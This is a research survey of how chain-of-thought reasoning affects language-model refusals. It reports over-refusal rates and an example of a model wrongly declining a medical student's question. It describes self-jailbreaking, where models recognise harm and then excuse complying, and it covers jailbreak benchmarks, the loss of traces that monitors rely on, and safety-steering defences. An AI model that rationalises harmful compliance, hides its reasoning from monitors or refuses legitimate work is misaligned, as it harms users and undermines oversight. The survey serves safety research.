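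The developer influences whether and how much Claude thinks by setting one of up to five effort levels, depending on the model. At low effort, Claude keeps thinking to a minimum and skips it for simple tasks. At medium effort, it thinks moderately and may skip thinking for simple queries. At high effort, the default for most models, it thinks on most requests that would benefit. At the two levels above high, it thinks more often and more deeply, with no limit on length at the highest.

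Effort levels are only guidance, and none guarantees that Claude will think. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Steering thinking* said that Claude always thought at the top two levels, but the current version omits this. When using tools, Claude tends to do most of its reasoning right after the user's message and may skip thinking when it only has to process a tool's result. It also tends to think less per request as a conversation gets longer.

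Developers can also use the prompt to ask for more or less thinking, either for a whole conversation or for a single message. Anthropic warns that the result can depend on the exact wording and advises developers to test their prompts on their own requests. On Claude Haiku 5.5, asking for a direct answer does not reliably reduce thinking.

Anthropic recommends effort as the way to control the depth of thinking. But effort also affects how many files Claude reads, how much it checks its work, and how far it continues before consulting the user, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. Comparing low and high effort therefore doesn't isolate the effect of thinking. If a model is less safe at low effort, the cause could be a shorter trace, less checking, or both.

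Adaptive thinking does the same job as the research selectors and has a similar stated criterion. The documentation describes the decision as based on complexity and benefit to the answer. It does not mention possible harm or give figures for how often Claude chooses well, so an outsider cannot tell whether Claude thinks before answering a short, easy but dangerous question.

### The switch is disappearing

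Anthropic has gradually removed the option to turn thinking off. The table summarises the settings that its documentation lists for each model.

| Claude models | Thinking by default | Can a developer turn it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 to 4.8, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Off | Yes |
| Sonnet 5 | On | Yes |
| Opus 5, Haiku 5.5 | On | Yes, at high effort or below |
| Sonnet 5.5 | On | Only the thinking before the response, at high effort or below |
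| Opus 5.5, Fable 5 to 5.2, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 to 5.2 | On | No |

Where developers can still turn thinking off, doing so can make a model less reliable with tools. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 without thinking sometimes writes a tool call as ordinary text, so the tool never runs. Haiku 5.5 without thinking can skip a tool call it needs when the developer also asks for JSON output.

The change limits outside research on Anthropic's strongest models. Researchers can force an empty trace on an open model, and they can still switch thinking off in Sonnet 5, but they can do neither with Fable 5.2. They can only compare requests where Claude thought with requests where it didn't. Because whether Claude thinks depends partly on a request's difficulty, results for the two groups would differ even if thinking had no effect. An adaptive model can still answer without thinking when it classifies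 a request as simple.

### Safety by mode in Anthropic's system cards

For several earlier Claude models, Anthropic published safety results in both modes. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Opus 4.1 covers two models, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 covers four. Both documents report the share of harmful requests that received a harmless response and the over-refusal rate on harmless requests about sensitive subjects. These figures are more useful than most research results on thinking modes because they include both measures.

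The 2025 tests were in English, but the standard 2026 tests used seven languages and an updated set of prompts, so the scores are not directly comparable. The 2026 card also includes a harder, experimental set of 140,000 English prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful requests state their purpose less openly, and the harmless ones come with elaborate justifications or an academic setting. Each cell shows the result with thinking off, then on.

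| Test | Model | Harmless responses (%) | Over-refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, standard | Opus 4 | 96.88 → 97.67 | 0.09 → 0.01 |
| 2025, standard | Opus 4.1 | 98.45 → 99.06 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| 2026, standard | Sonnet 4.5 | 97.37 → 98.53 | 0.10 → 0.07 |
| 2026, standard | Haiku 4.5 | 98.45 → 98.95 | 0.33 → 0.20 |
| 2026, standard | Opus 4.5 | 99.57 → 99.82 | 0.74 → 0.93 |
| 2026, standard | Opus 4.6 | 99.53 → 99.74 | 0.80 → 0.56 |
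| 2026, harder | Sonnet 4.5 | 98.44 → 98.35 | 11.69 → 5.32 |
| 2026, harder | Haiku 4.5 | 99.05 → 98.19 | 7.15 → 4.87 |
| 2026, harder | Opus 4.5 | 99.13 → 99.42 | 0.95 → 0.71 |
| 2026, harder | Opus 4.6 | 99.11 → 99.25 | 0.06 → 0.02 |

On the standard tests, all six models gave harmless responses slightly more often with thinking on, and five of them also refused fewer harmless requests. Mao and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen3. The difference may come from Anthropic's safety training or from the prompts, since the standard tests contain clear violations and WildJailbreak contains disguised ones.

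Thinking had its largest effects on harmless requests in the harder test. It cut Sonnet 4.5's over-refusal rate by more than half, or about 64 fewer wrong refusals per 1,000 requests. In one example, a medical student described an emergency-medicine course at length and then asked about common symptoms of chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 declined, partly because the detailed background looked like an attempt to seem legitimate. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 answered the same question because it focused on what the student was asking for.

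The results for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 suggest that a model can become noticeably more likely to refuse a harmless but suspicious-looking request when it does not think. The studies of forced skipping did not test this. The Claude results are only suggestive for the distilled models, because Anthropic trained Claude's no-thinking mode.

With thinking on, Haiku 4.5's wrong refusals on the harder test fell from about 72 to 49 per 1,000 harmless requests, but its harmful responses rose from about 10 to 18 per 1,000 harmful requests. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of a product's users make harmful requests and how serious the harm would be.

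### What scores near 100% can show

When scores are close to 100%, the failure rate is more informative than the success rate. Thinking raised Opus 4.6's score on the standard test by only 0.21 percentage points, but it cut the rate of harmful responses by 45%, from 0.47% to 0.26%. For Opus 4.5 the reduction was 58%. Such changes could affect many conversations at the scale of a commercial service.

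A difference this small is only meaningful with a large number of prompts. For Opus 4.6, the margins of error are 0.07 points with thinking off and 0.06 with it on, so the gain is well outside them. For Opus 4 they are 0.65 and 0.56. If the two measurements are independent, the margin for their difference is

√(0.65² + 0.56²) ≈ 0.86 points

which is larger than the measured gain of 0.79. That gain could be chance.

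Margins of error account for random variation in sampling, but not for the choice of test. Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest over-refusal rate of the four models on the 2026 standard test, at 0.09% across both modes, but the highest on the harder test, at 8.50%. Opus 4.6's rate fell from 0.68% on the standard test to 0.04% on the harder one. Anthropic suggests that Opus 4.6's rate fell because the harder test was only in English and left out a category on powerful explosives, where the model was more cautious. A near-perfect score shows that a model handles one set of prompts well, but a modest change in wording, language or subject can reverse the ranking.

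Anthropic acknowledges that recent models have saturated its standard tests, which makes it hard to detect changes between models. The harder harmful requests helped little, because every model still responded harmlessly to more than 98% of them in both modes. These are also single requests, so the scores do not measure how a model would respond to someone who persists through a long conversation or designs a jailbreak prompt specifically for it.

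The figures by mode describe models that Anthropic has since replaced. For the later Opus 5, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. It also found that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions used on the claude.ai website than without them. A comparison of thinking modes that leaves out these instructions may therefore not match what users of the website experience.

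### Less for overseers to read

When a model skips its trace, anyone monitoring it has to rely on its answer and actions. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and that no other method can yet fully replace reading it. Even when thinking is on, the trace may not be trustworthy. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what its thinking contains. With adaptive thinking, the model also decides whether to produce a trace, so a monitor that depends on traces gets the fewest on requests that the model considers simple.

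## How thinking changes the decision to refuse

Researchers explain the effect of thinking on refusals in two main ways. In the self-jailbreak account, the model recognises that a request is harmful but finds an excuse to answer while it thinks. In the early-decision account, the model has largely settled on refusing or complying before it starts to think, and the trace mostly follows that choice. The two accounts have different implications for zero-thinking. If faulty reasoning leads the model to comply, an empty trace removes the cause of that compliance. If the model decides before thinking, an empty trace should change few outcomes, and any large rise in refusals needs another explanation, such as a general shift towards refusing.

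### Unsafe traces and unsafe answers

If faulty reasoning causes unsafe answers, unsafe traces and unsafe answers should occur together. Jiang and colleagues (first two rows below) had Llama-Guard rate the traces and answers of seven R1 models separately. Zhao and colleagues (other four rows) similarly analysed four models. All figures are percentages of responses.

| Models and test | Both safe | Safe trace, unsafe answer | Unsafe trace, safe answer | Both unsafe |
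|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 family, StrongReject | 41.1 | 1.7 | 22.4 | 34.8 |
| R1 family, WildJailbreak | 49.0 | 6.5 | 8.1 | 36.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B, WildJailbreak | 11.20 | 8.45 | 17.05 | 63.30 |
| QwQ-32B, WildJailbreak | 3.10 | 5.45 | 7.55 | 83.90 |
| OpenThinker-7B, WildJailbreak | 0.00 | 0.95 | 12.45 | 86.60 |
| OpenThinker-32B, WildJailbreak | 0.15 | 1.40 | 5.65 | 92.80 |

In the R1 family, traces and answers usually match in safety. On StrongReject, 61% of unsafe traces ended in an unsafe answer, compared with 4% of safe traces. On WildJailbreak, the figures were 82% and 12%.

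Zhao and colleagues' results show a weaker link between the safety of a trace and the safety of the answer. For R1-Distill-Llama-70B, 79% of unsafe traces and 43% of safe ones ended in an unsafe answer. For OpenThinker-32B the figures were 94% and 90%, so the safety of a trace barely predicted the safety of the answer. The scoring partly explains this. The total share of safe answers equals the refusal rate in their main results, so a harmless reply that does not refuse counts as unsafe.

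Even a strong link between unsafe traces and unsafe answers would not show whether the unsafe thinking came before the decision to comply. A model that was going to comply from the start would probably begin drafting the harmful answer in its trace, so the trace and the answer would both be unsafe.

### Recognising harm and answering anyway

Mao and colleagues divided each reasoning trace into three stages. In the first, risk awareness, the model may identify a danger. In risk analysis it considers what the danger means, and in response strategy it chooses how to reply. They ran several models on 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts. Llama-Guard judged the answers, and an Alibaba chat model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged whether the first stage explicitly identified a risk.

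In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases that Mao and colleagues analysed, the model gave an unsafe answer after its trace had identified the harm. They call this pattern self-jailbreak, and it accounted for 93.7% of the unsafe cases from DeepSeek-R1. Some other unsafe answers followed a trace that missed the harm.

The self-jailbreaks fell into three types. In 57 to 59% of cases, depending on the model, the model concluded that adding a warning made it acceptable to answer. In 37 to 41%, it reinterpreted the request as innocent, for example by assuming that the user was a student. The remaining 2 to 5% involved faulty logic. The term "self-jailbreak" fits the largest group poorly, because a model that answers with a warning still treats the request as risky but has a bad policy for risky requests.

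The labels seem reliable, since the automated classification of self-jailbreaks correlated at 0.83 and 0.85 with the judgements of two human experts. But they describe what the trace contains, which may not be what caused the answer. The 93.7% figure also depends on how often R1's traces contain a mention of risk. If nearly all of them did, including those that end in refusal, then nearly every unsafe answer would follow such a mention, even if the later reasoning made no difference.

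Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, use the same term more narrowly, for unsafe answers whose trace contains at least one sentence arguing around the safety rules. They tested reasoning models from several developers on StrongReject with 500 tokens of thinking. The models gave unsafe answers 60 to 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the non-reasoning models they were built from. Self-jailbreaking accounted for 20 to 60% of the unsafe answers, and the rest had some other cause. The reasoning models gave unsafe answers even though, when asked directly whether each request was safe, they labelled 95 to 99% of the requests unsafe.

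Yong and Bach also ran an experiment that comes closer to showing cause. They took 102 cases in which s1.1-7B had written an excuse, kept the trace up to that sentence unchanged, and had the model rewrite the sentence until it was no longer an excuse. They measured two quantities in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. One tracks the model's readiness to comply, and the other tracks its estimate of how harmful the request is.

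| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten sentence | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The excuses clearly affected the model's internal state, but these scores do not measure how many final answers the rewriting would have changed. When Yong and Bach artificially raised perceived harmfulness after an excuse, the model refused more often, so perceived harmfulness does influence whether the model refuses.

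Another measurement supports the early-decision account. At the last token of the prompt, before any thinking, s1.1-7B already leaned strongly towards complying with the StrongReject requests, while the chat model it was trained from leaned strongly against. Training on 1,000 reasoning examples had apparently changed the model's initial leaning, and the excuses in its thinking then pushed it further towards complying.

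### Predicting the outcome from the first token

The most thorough case that models decide early whether to refuse is *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, which Ri, Panigrahi and Arora released in June 2026. They tested four open models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning (14B) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

Their 2,500 harmful prompts consist of 2,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak and 500 from FORTRESS, a set written by experts on national security and public safety. The 2,885 harmless prompts come from three collections designed to provoke wrong refusals: OR-Bench-Hard, FalseReject and CoCoNot. Some analyses add two more collections, for a total of 6,750 harmless prompts. Four safety classifiers label each answer, ignoring the trace. When the researchers need a yes-or-no label, an answer counts as a refusal if at least three classifiers label it as one.

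With full deliberation, the models refused the following shares.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.1 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 29.4 | 21.2 | 8.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 52.7 | 38.5 | 14.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.5 | 44.9 | 28.6 |

Both sets of prompts are deliberately difficult, and the models are bad at telling the harmful ones from the harmless ones. Olmo and Qwen3-8B are almost equally bad at this, although Olmo refused more than twice as many harmful prompts.

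Ri and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to find out when they could predict whether the model would eventually refuse. The probe was a logistic regression on the final layer's activations at the first token of the trace, reduced to 100 dimensions. They scored it only on prompts it had not seen in training.

The probes had AUROC scores between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen prompt that the model later refused above a randomly chosen one that it later answered. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. When the researchers turned the ratings into yes-or-no predictions, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on refusals and on compliance) was between 76% and 88%.

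The model's activations predict the outcome much better than the text of the first token does. On the two prompt sets together, the activation probe scored between 0.90 and 0.97, while a control probe given only the token's text scored between 0.50 and 0.60. The signal from probes trained at points along the prompt was weak over most of its length and rose sharply near the end. Five more models, including Qwen3-32B and two distilled from R1, showed a similar pattern on a simpler measure. Refusals and compliance were well separated at the first thinking token, less so in the middle of the trace, and well separated again at its end.

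### How much answers from one prefix disagree

A prediction made at the first token could still fail if later thinking often changed the outcome. Ri and colleagues therefore sampled eight traces for each prompt, cut each one after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from each cut-off point. If q is the share of those eight answers that refuse, their measure of disagreement is

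continuation variance = average of 4q(1 − q) over the traces

A prefix scores 0 if all eight of its answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. Suppose that seven of a prompt's eight prefixes score 0, while the eighth produces six refusals and two compliant answers. The eighth scores 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75, so the prompt's average is 0.75 / 8 ≈ 0.09. If every answer were a coin toss, the expected average would be 0.875 rather than 1, because eight tosses often split unevenly.

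All four models scored below 0.2 after only a fifth of the trace, and the score fell further as the prefixes got longer. Ri and colleagues conclude that thinking works more like completing a prefix than like revising a decision.

The measure alone cannot show that a model decided before it wrote a given prefix, because it compares only answers given from the same point in a trace. If a model always refused after 20% of its trace and always complied after 100%, it would score 0 at both points although its decision had reversed. Two traces for one prompt could also start in opposite directions and each score 0. Low variance shows only that the model's answer is stable once it has written the prefix. In the researchers' test of different thinking lengths, compliance tended to rise with more thinking in three of the models, so later thinking does have some effect.

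### Changes of stance

Traces often look as if the model is weighing whether to refuse. Ri and colleagues sampled four traces for each of 500 prompts and had three commercial language models label every sentence as neutral or as leaning towards refusal or compliance. Between 15 and 34% of the traces switched at least once from one leaning to the other.

For each change, they cut the trace just before and just after it and sampled 100 final answers from each point. If the model refuses in 4 of 100 answers before it writes several sentences about safety, and in 6 of 100 afterwards, the text has shifted towards refusing but the refusal rate has barely changed. Between 71% and 92% of changes had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. About three quarters of the changes occurred when at least 95% of the sampled answers already agreed.

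Some changes without a significant effect may still have had a modest one. With 100 answers on each side, a shift in the refusal rate from 50% to 60% would usually not be significant at the 5% level. When a change did have a significant effect, it moved the outcome in the direction the text indicated 87 to 98% of the time. The models evidently can revise a decision while thinking, but they rarely do. Such changes averaged 0.09 to 0.19 per trace, or about one in every five to eleven traces.

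A model can also reason its way into complying without changing its stance, if its trace favours compliance from the first sentence. This part of the study would not detect such cases.

### Thinking tested against both errors

The most direct test compares the same model with and without thinking. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt in each mode and labelled the prompt by the majority of those answers. Depending on the model and prompt set, 70 to 97% of prompts had the same label in both modes.

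With thinking, no model improved on both over-refusal and harmful compliance. Thinking made Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi-4-Reasoning more compliant, which reduced over-refusal but increased harmful compliance. It made gpt-oss-20b refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless. More lenient measures, which count any shift in the refusal rate, gave much the same result, with a mild exception for Phi-4-Reasoning. Forcing the models to think past their natural stopping point changed little. The safety defences tested in the same paper also mostly reduced one error while increasing the other.

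These results cast doubt on the refusal gains that Zhao and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues reported for zero-thinking. Skipping the trace reverses the effect of thinking, so it should make three of these four models refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless. A higher refusal rate on harmful prompts is therefore not, by itself, evidence of better judgement. Skipping the trace should make gpt-oss-20b comply with more harmful prompts.

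It is still unknown how much of the earlier gains came from over-refusal, because none of the four models is one of the distilled models from early 2025. Thinking changed the label of at most 30% of prompts here, a much smaller effect than an empty trace had on R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The harmless prompts were also chosen to look suspicious, so ordinary questions would be less affected, as Rager and colleagues' test with everyday queries suggests.

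### What a probe can prove

A probe shows that the activations contain information about the outcome, but not that the model uses this information or that the trace is irrelevant. Suppose a model would refuse all of 100 harmful prompts without thinking, but when it thinks, it always writes the same kind of excuse on 50 of them and then complies. A probe could identify those 50 before the first word of the trace, with an AUROC of 1, even though thinking caused all the harmful answers.

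Answers to questions that need little thought can normally be predicted early too. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) trained probes to predict small models' answers before they reasoned. The probes scored 0.81 to 1.00 on three of the four tasks, and 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. The scores for refusals are closer to those for tasks that models can largely do without thinking, although the models and tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

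Changing a model's activations gives stronger causal evidence than reading them. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) showed that activations from before a model began to reason could often predict whether it would call a tool. Altering those activations flipped the model's behaviour in 7 to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the trace often justified the new choice. Early states can therefore shape both the reasoning and the action. This study tested tool use, not responses to harmful requests. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found causal evidence in one distilled 8B model that the trace helps to sustain a refusal.

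It can also be unclear what a probe has learned to detect. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked a refusal score through the traces of several reasoning models. In poorly aligned models, the score rose, stayed high, and dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Phi-4 and Qwen3's thinking models showed little or no drop. This appears to contradict Ri and colleagues, since a model that had chosen to comply at the first token should not keep a high refusal score until the last few.

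The training data may explain the conflict. Yin and colleagues trained their probe on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary replies to everyday ones. The probe may therefore have partly learned to detect harmful subjects, which a model can represent as harmful and still answer. Ri and colleagues trained on both refusals and compliant replies within both sets of prompts, so detecting harm was not enough to predict the outcome. Yin and colleagues also found that models refused more often when their thinking was cut short, which suggests that the thinking contributed to those models' failures to refuse.

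Despite these problems, activations predict whether an answer will be safe better than the text of the trace does. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) compared several ways of making this prediction. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of safe answers a method finds with the share of its "safe" predictions that are correct. For s1.1-7B on StrongReject, a probe using activations from the trace scored 69.1, while GPT-4.1-nano, reading the text, scored 52.1. People who read the traces also did worse than the probe. This is a reason to be cautious about self-jailbreak studies that infer causes from the text.

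The probe could use the first 20 sentences of a trace to predict the safety of an answer given up to 50 sentences later. This result fits a decision made during those 20 sentences as well as one made before the trace began.

### Evidence that thinking can help

Some tests suggest that thinking improves judgements about safety. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had small Qwen3 models choose the better of two responses, with thinking on and off. They presented each pair in both orders so that a preference for the first position could not affect the result. These are the accuracies on the safety questions of RewardBench, a test for such judges.

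| Model | Thinking off (%) | Thinking on (%) | Thinking off, with a written rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.77 | 48.11 | 43.99 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.59 | 71.69 | 84.46 |
| Qwen3-4B | 84.19 | 87.70 | 95.34 |

Thinking noticeably improved safety judgements only in the 4B model, by 3.5 points, while a rubric explaining what counts as a correct refusal improved them by 11. Thinking helped the same model much more on difficult chat comparisons and on reasoning, where it gained about 19 points. Safety judgements seem to depend more on knowing the rules than on working something out. A model may also be good at choosing between two finished responses but bad at deciding whether to answer a request. The reasoning models that Yong and Bach tested recognised nearly all the harmful requests but still answered many of them.

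Anthropic's results for Claude are stronger counter-evidence because they measure refusals directly. With thinking on, most of the models made fewer errors of both kinds on Anthropic's standard tests. The prompts in those tests were less heavily disguised than WildJailbreak's, but safety training may be able to produce a different result from the one Ri and colleagues found in their four models.

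They also did not test very large models. The largest had 20 billion parameters in the main experiments and 32 billion in the supplementary measurements. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b. On easy recall questions, they could read the final answer from the activations long before the text of the trace revealed it, but on hard science questions they found signs of real reasoning. It is untested whether a disguised harmful request is more like an easy question or a hard one for models of that size. Conversations in which the harmful purpose emerges over several turns are also untested.

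### How far both accounts can be true

The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. A prompt can put a model into a state that makes compliance likely, and the model can then write an excuse that leads it to comply. An observer could predict compliance at the first token, and rewriting the excuse could still prevent it. Yong and Bach found that s1.1-7B had a starting state that favoured compliance and that its excuses then made compliance more likely.

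How much the trace affects the decision to refuse varies between models. The four models that Ri and colleagues tested give the same response to most prompts with or without a trace, so the early-decision account explains most cases. Removing the trace also changes little for the OpenThinker models on disguised requests, because they comply either way.

Models distilled from R1 fit the self-jailbreak account better. Chen and colleagues conclude that these models become less safe only when they think, although part of the difference may arise because an empty trace acts as a cue to refuse. Either way, harmful compliance on WildJailbreak stayed high even with 32 tokens of thinking, so the decisive part of the trace must be short. Any excuse that matters would have to appear in the first sentence or two, and most later deliberation would have little influence on whether the models refuse.

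## Steering or training the thinking towards safety

Skipping the trace removes useful reasoning along with harmful excuses. The alternative is to keep the trace and change its content, either by adding text while the model thinks or by training the model on safer traces. Both approaches rest on the assumption that a model will behave more safely if it thinks about the right things.

### Deliberative alignment

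This assumption became prominent with *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, December 2024), which describes the safety training of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models. Deliberative alignment teaches models the text of the safety rules and how to apply them, whereas earlier safety training mostly showed models examples of good and bad answers and left them to infer the rules.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment method starts by giving a reasoning model a prompt together with the relevant part of the company's safety policy. The model writes a trace that applies the policy, followed by an answer, and a judge model that also has the policy filters out poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules. In a later reinforcement learning stage, a judge with the policy scores new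 answers. This judge does not see the traces, because rewarding good-looking traces could teach the model to write misleading ones.

Guan and colleagues reported that o1 achieved a better balance than GPT-4o and other leading models between refusing jailbreak prompts from StrongReject and answering harmless prompts from XSTest. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because o1 and GPT-4o also differ in other ways.

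Outside researchers can test the claim on the open gpt-oss models, which OpenAI also trained with deliberative alignment. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, gpt-oss-20b complied with 23.0% of harmful WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 47.6% to 85.7% for three other open models. More thinking made it comply less, as expected from OpenAI's account, but also increased over-refusal. The model wrongly refused 7.9% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 58.1% of those in the more difficult OR-Bench-Hard, so measuring over-refusal only with XSTest would miss most of the problem.

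### Training on safe traces

Jiang and colleagues built SafeChain, a training set of 40,000 prompts with safe traces and answers. According to Kim and colleagues, Jiang's team sampled 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and generated five responses to each with R1-Distill-Llama-70B. They kept a prompt only if Llama Guard 3 rated all five responses safe.

After training on SafeChain, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave safe responses to 53.4% of StrongReject requests, up from 36.4%, and its coding score stayed at 39.6%. Training the same model on direct refusals written by GPT-3.5 raised safety to 95.2% but cut the coding score to 14.5%. Learning to answer without a trace evidently damaged the model's reasoning. Without any of this training, giving the model an empty trace made 99.7% of its responses safe.

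SafeChain's filter may explain the modest gain. If the teacher responds safely to a prompt with probability α, the prompt passes the filter with probability α⁵, which is 59% for α = 0.9 but only 3% for α = 0.5. The filter therefore discards most of the prompts that the teacher handles badly, which matter most for training a student.

The teacher can also make a safer student less safe. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on SafeChain and found that its rate of harmful responses to StrongReject rose from 4.47% to 38.95%. Jiang and colleagues had found that 44.7% of the teacher's responses to that benchmark were unsafe, so the student may have learned to behave like its teacher.

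Lee and colleagues also tested DirectRefusal, which trains the model on refusals that all follow the same fixed reasoning trace. It cut R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's rate of harmful responses on StrongReject from 63.58% to 33.55%. But the model then refused 43.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 1.2%, so much of the gain probably came from refusing more prompts of every kind.

### A fixed safety opening

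The simplest way to steer a trace is to write its beginning. SafePath, from Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), starts the trace with "Let's think about safety first" and lets the model continue. One version inserts the sentence for every prompt and needs no training, while the other trains the model to write it when a prompt is harmful.

The trained version had little effect in the main tests by Lee and colleagues. Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful responses to HarmBench barely changed, from 35.05% to 35.22%. The rate fell to 21.76% when they trained the model on as many prompts as their own method used, so the original training may have used too little data.

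### Steering the first few steps

SafeThink adds text only when the trace looks dangerous. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested it on models that reason about images as well as text. After each reasoning step, Llama Guard 3 scores the trace from −1 to 1. If the score is below 0, SafeThink discards the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and has the model try again.

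The paper compares this method directly with ZeroThink and LessThink. The table gives averages over several models. A harmful prompt counts as a successful attack if GPT-4 finds harmful content in the trace or answer of any of three responses. MathVista tests mathematical reasoning about images.

| Defence | Harmful compliance (%) | MathVista accuracy (%) | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|
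| None | 44.01 | 63.51 | 7.6 |
| ZeroThink | 31.09 | 54.41 | 4.6 |
| LessThink | 31.78 | 52.98 | 5.2 |
| SafePath, untrained version | 31.75 | 60.86 | 7.3 |
| SafeThink | 5.30 | 63.46 | 7.9 |

SafeThink was by far the safest method and barely reduced accuracy. ZeroThink was faster, but it lowered accuracy by 9 points, and the models still produced harmful content on almost a third of the prompts, even though there was no reasoning trace for the judge to flag. ZeroThink's near-perfect results on the models distilled from R1 evidently do not extend to these models.

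Steering within the first one to three steps was usually enough. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that a model can accept a disguised request after only a few dozen tokens of thinking. When Ghosal and colleagues sampled up to 20 candidates for the next step without the added phrase, even the safest scored below the threshold, but with the phrase two candidates were enough. Adding "Wait, think again" instead also failed, so mentioning safety seems to matter more than pausing.

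The chosen phrase may work less well on other benchmarks, because GPT-4 proposed the candidates after reading unsafe traces from the same four benchmarks used for testing. The paper also has no baseline in which Llama Guard 3 simply blocks flagged responses, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the guard model alone. MathVista contains ordinary mathematics problems, so it does not test whether SafeThink refuses harmless requests that look suspicious.

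### Reminders where the model is certain

SafeRemind, from Kim and colleagues, needs no guard model. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next token:

H = −Σ_v p_v log p_v

where p_v is the probability of token v. One might expect a reminder to work best when the model is hesitating and entropy is high, but SafeRemind inserts it when entropy is low.

In 87 traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, paragraphs in which the model questioned whether a request was safe made up 15% of the traces that led to safe answers and 4% of those that led to unsafe ones. Entropy tended to be lower just before these paragraphs, averaging 1.30 compared with 1.47 before other kinds of paragraph. Kim and colleagues infer that the model has committed to a path when entropy is low and may need a prompt to reconsider. The difference in entropy is small, though, and the sample has only 92 paragraphs that question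 safety.

At the end of each paragraph, SafeRemind checks the entropy of the next token. The first time the entropy falls below 0.5, SafeRemind adds a reminder that lists categories of harm and warns that a disclaimer may not be enough. The warning addresses the excuse Mao and colleagues found most often, that a harmful answer is acceptable if it comes with a caution.

The table shows R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with the reminder in different places. JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful requests.

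| Reminder | JailbreakBench, safe (%) | XSTest, harmless prompts refused (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 4.4 | 88.4 |
| Always in the prompt | 86.0 | 29.2 | 63.2 |
| Always in the trace | 100.0 | 31.6 | 79.6 |
| At low entropy (SafeRemind) | 90.0 | 19.2 | 86.2 |

Timing the reminder preserved most of the mathematics score, but over-refusal still more than quadrupled. Allowing up to four reminders raised safety to 97.0% and over-refusal to 24.4%. The model avoided questions such as "What kind of drug is crack?"

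These over-refusal rates may be too high, because Kim and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, including the word "illegal". A reminder about crime could make that word more common in helpful answers. They compared SafeRemind with SafeChain and a method for ordinary chat models, but not with zero-thinking.

### Training a model on its own refusals

ThinkSafe (Lee et al., January 2026) avoids the problem of an unsuitable teacher by having the model generate its own training data. For harmful prompts, the researchers add an instruction telling the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. The model writes a trace and a refusal in its own style, and it answers harmless prompts normally. The researchers use Llama Guard 3 to remove unsafe responses, then fine-tune the model on the rest without the added instruction.

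The argument for this approach uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let p be the original model's distribution over responses to a prompt, α the probability that a response passes the safety filter, and p⁺ the distribution p restricted to responses that pass. For any training target r that contains only passing responses,

KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

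Giving up unsafe responses makes the first term unavoidable. The second term is zero only if r equals p⁺, meaning that the safe responses keep their original proportions.

Suppose a model gives an unsafe response half the time, one kind of safe response 30% of the time and another kind 20%. Training it to give only safe responses means a divergence from the original model of at least log 2, or 0.69. Keeping the model's own 60 to 40 ratio of safe responses achieves this minimum, while a teacher that writes them in a ratio of 10 to 90 adds 0.55. ThinkSafe also adds some divergence on harmful prompts, because its added instruction changes the proportions. The theory therefore only gives the conditions under which ThinkSafe's target is closer to the original model than a teacher's, and a small divergence does not guarantee that the model keeps its reasoning ability.

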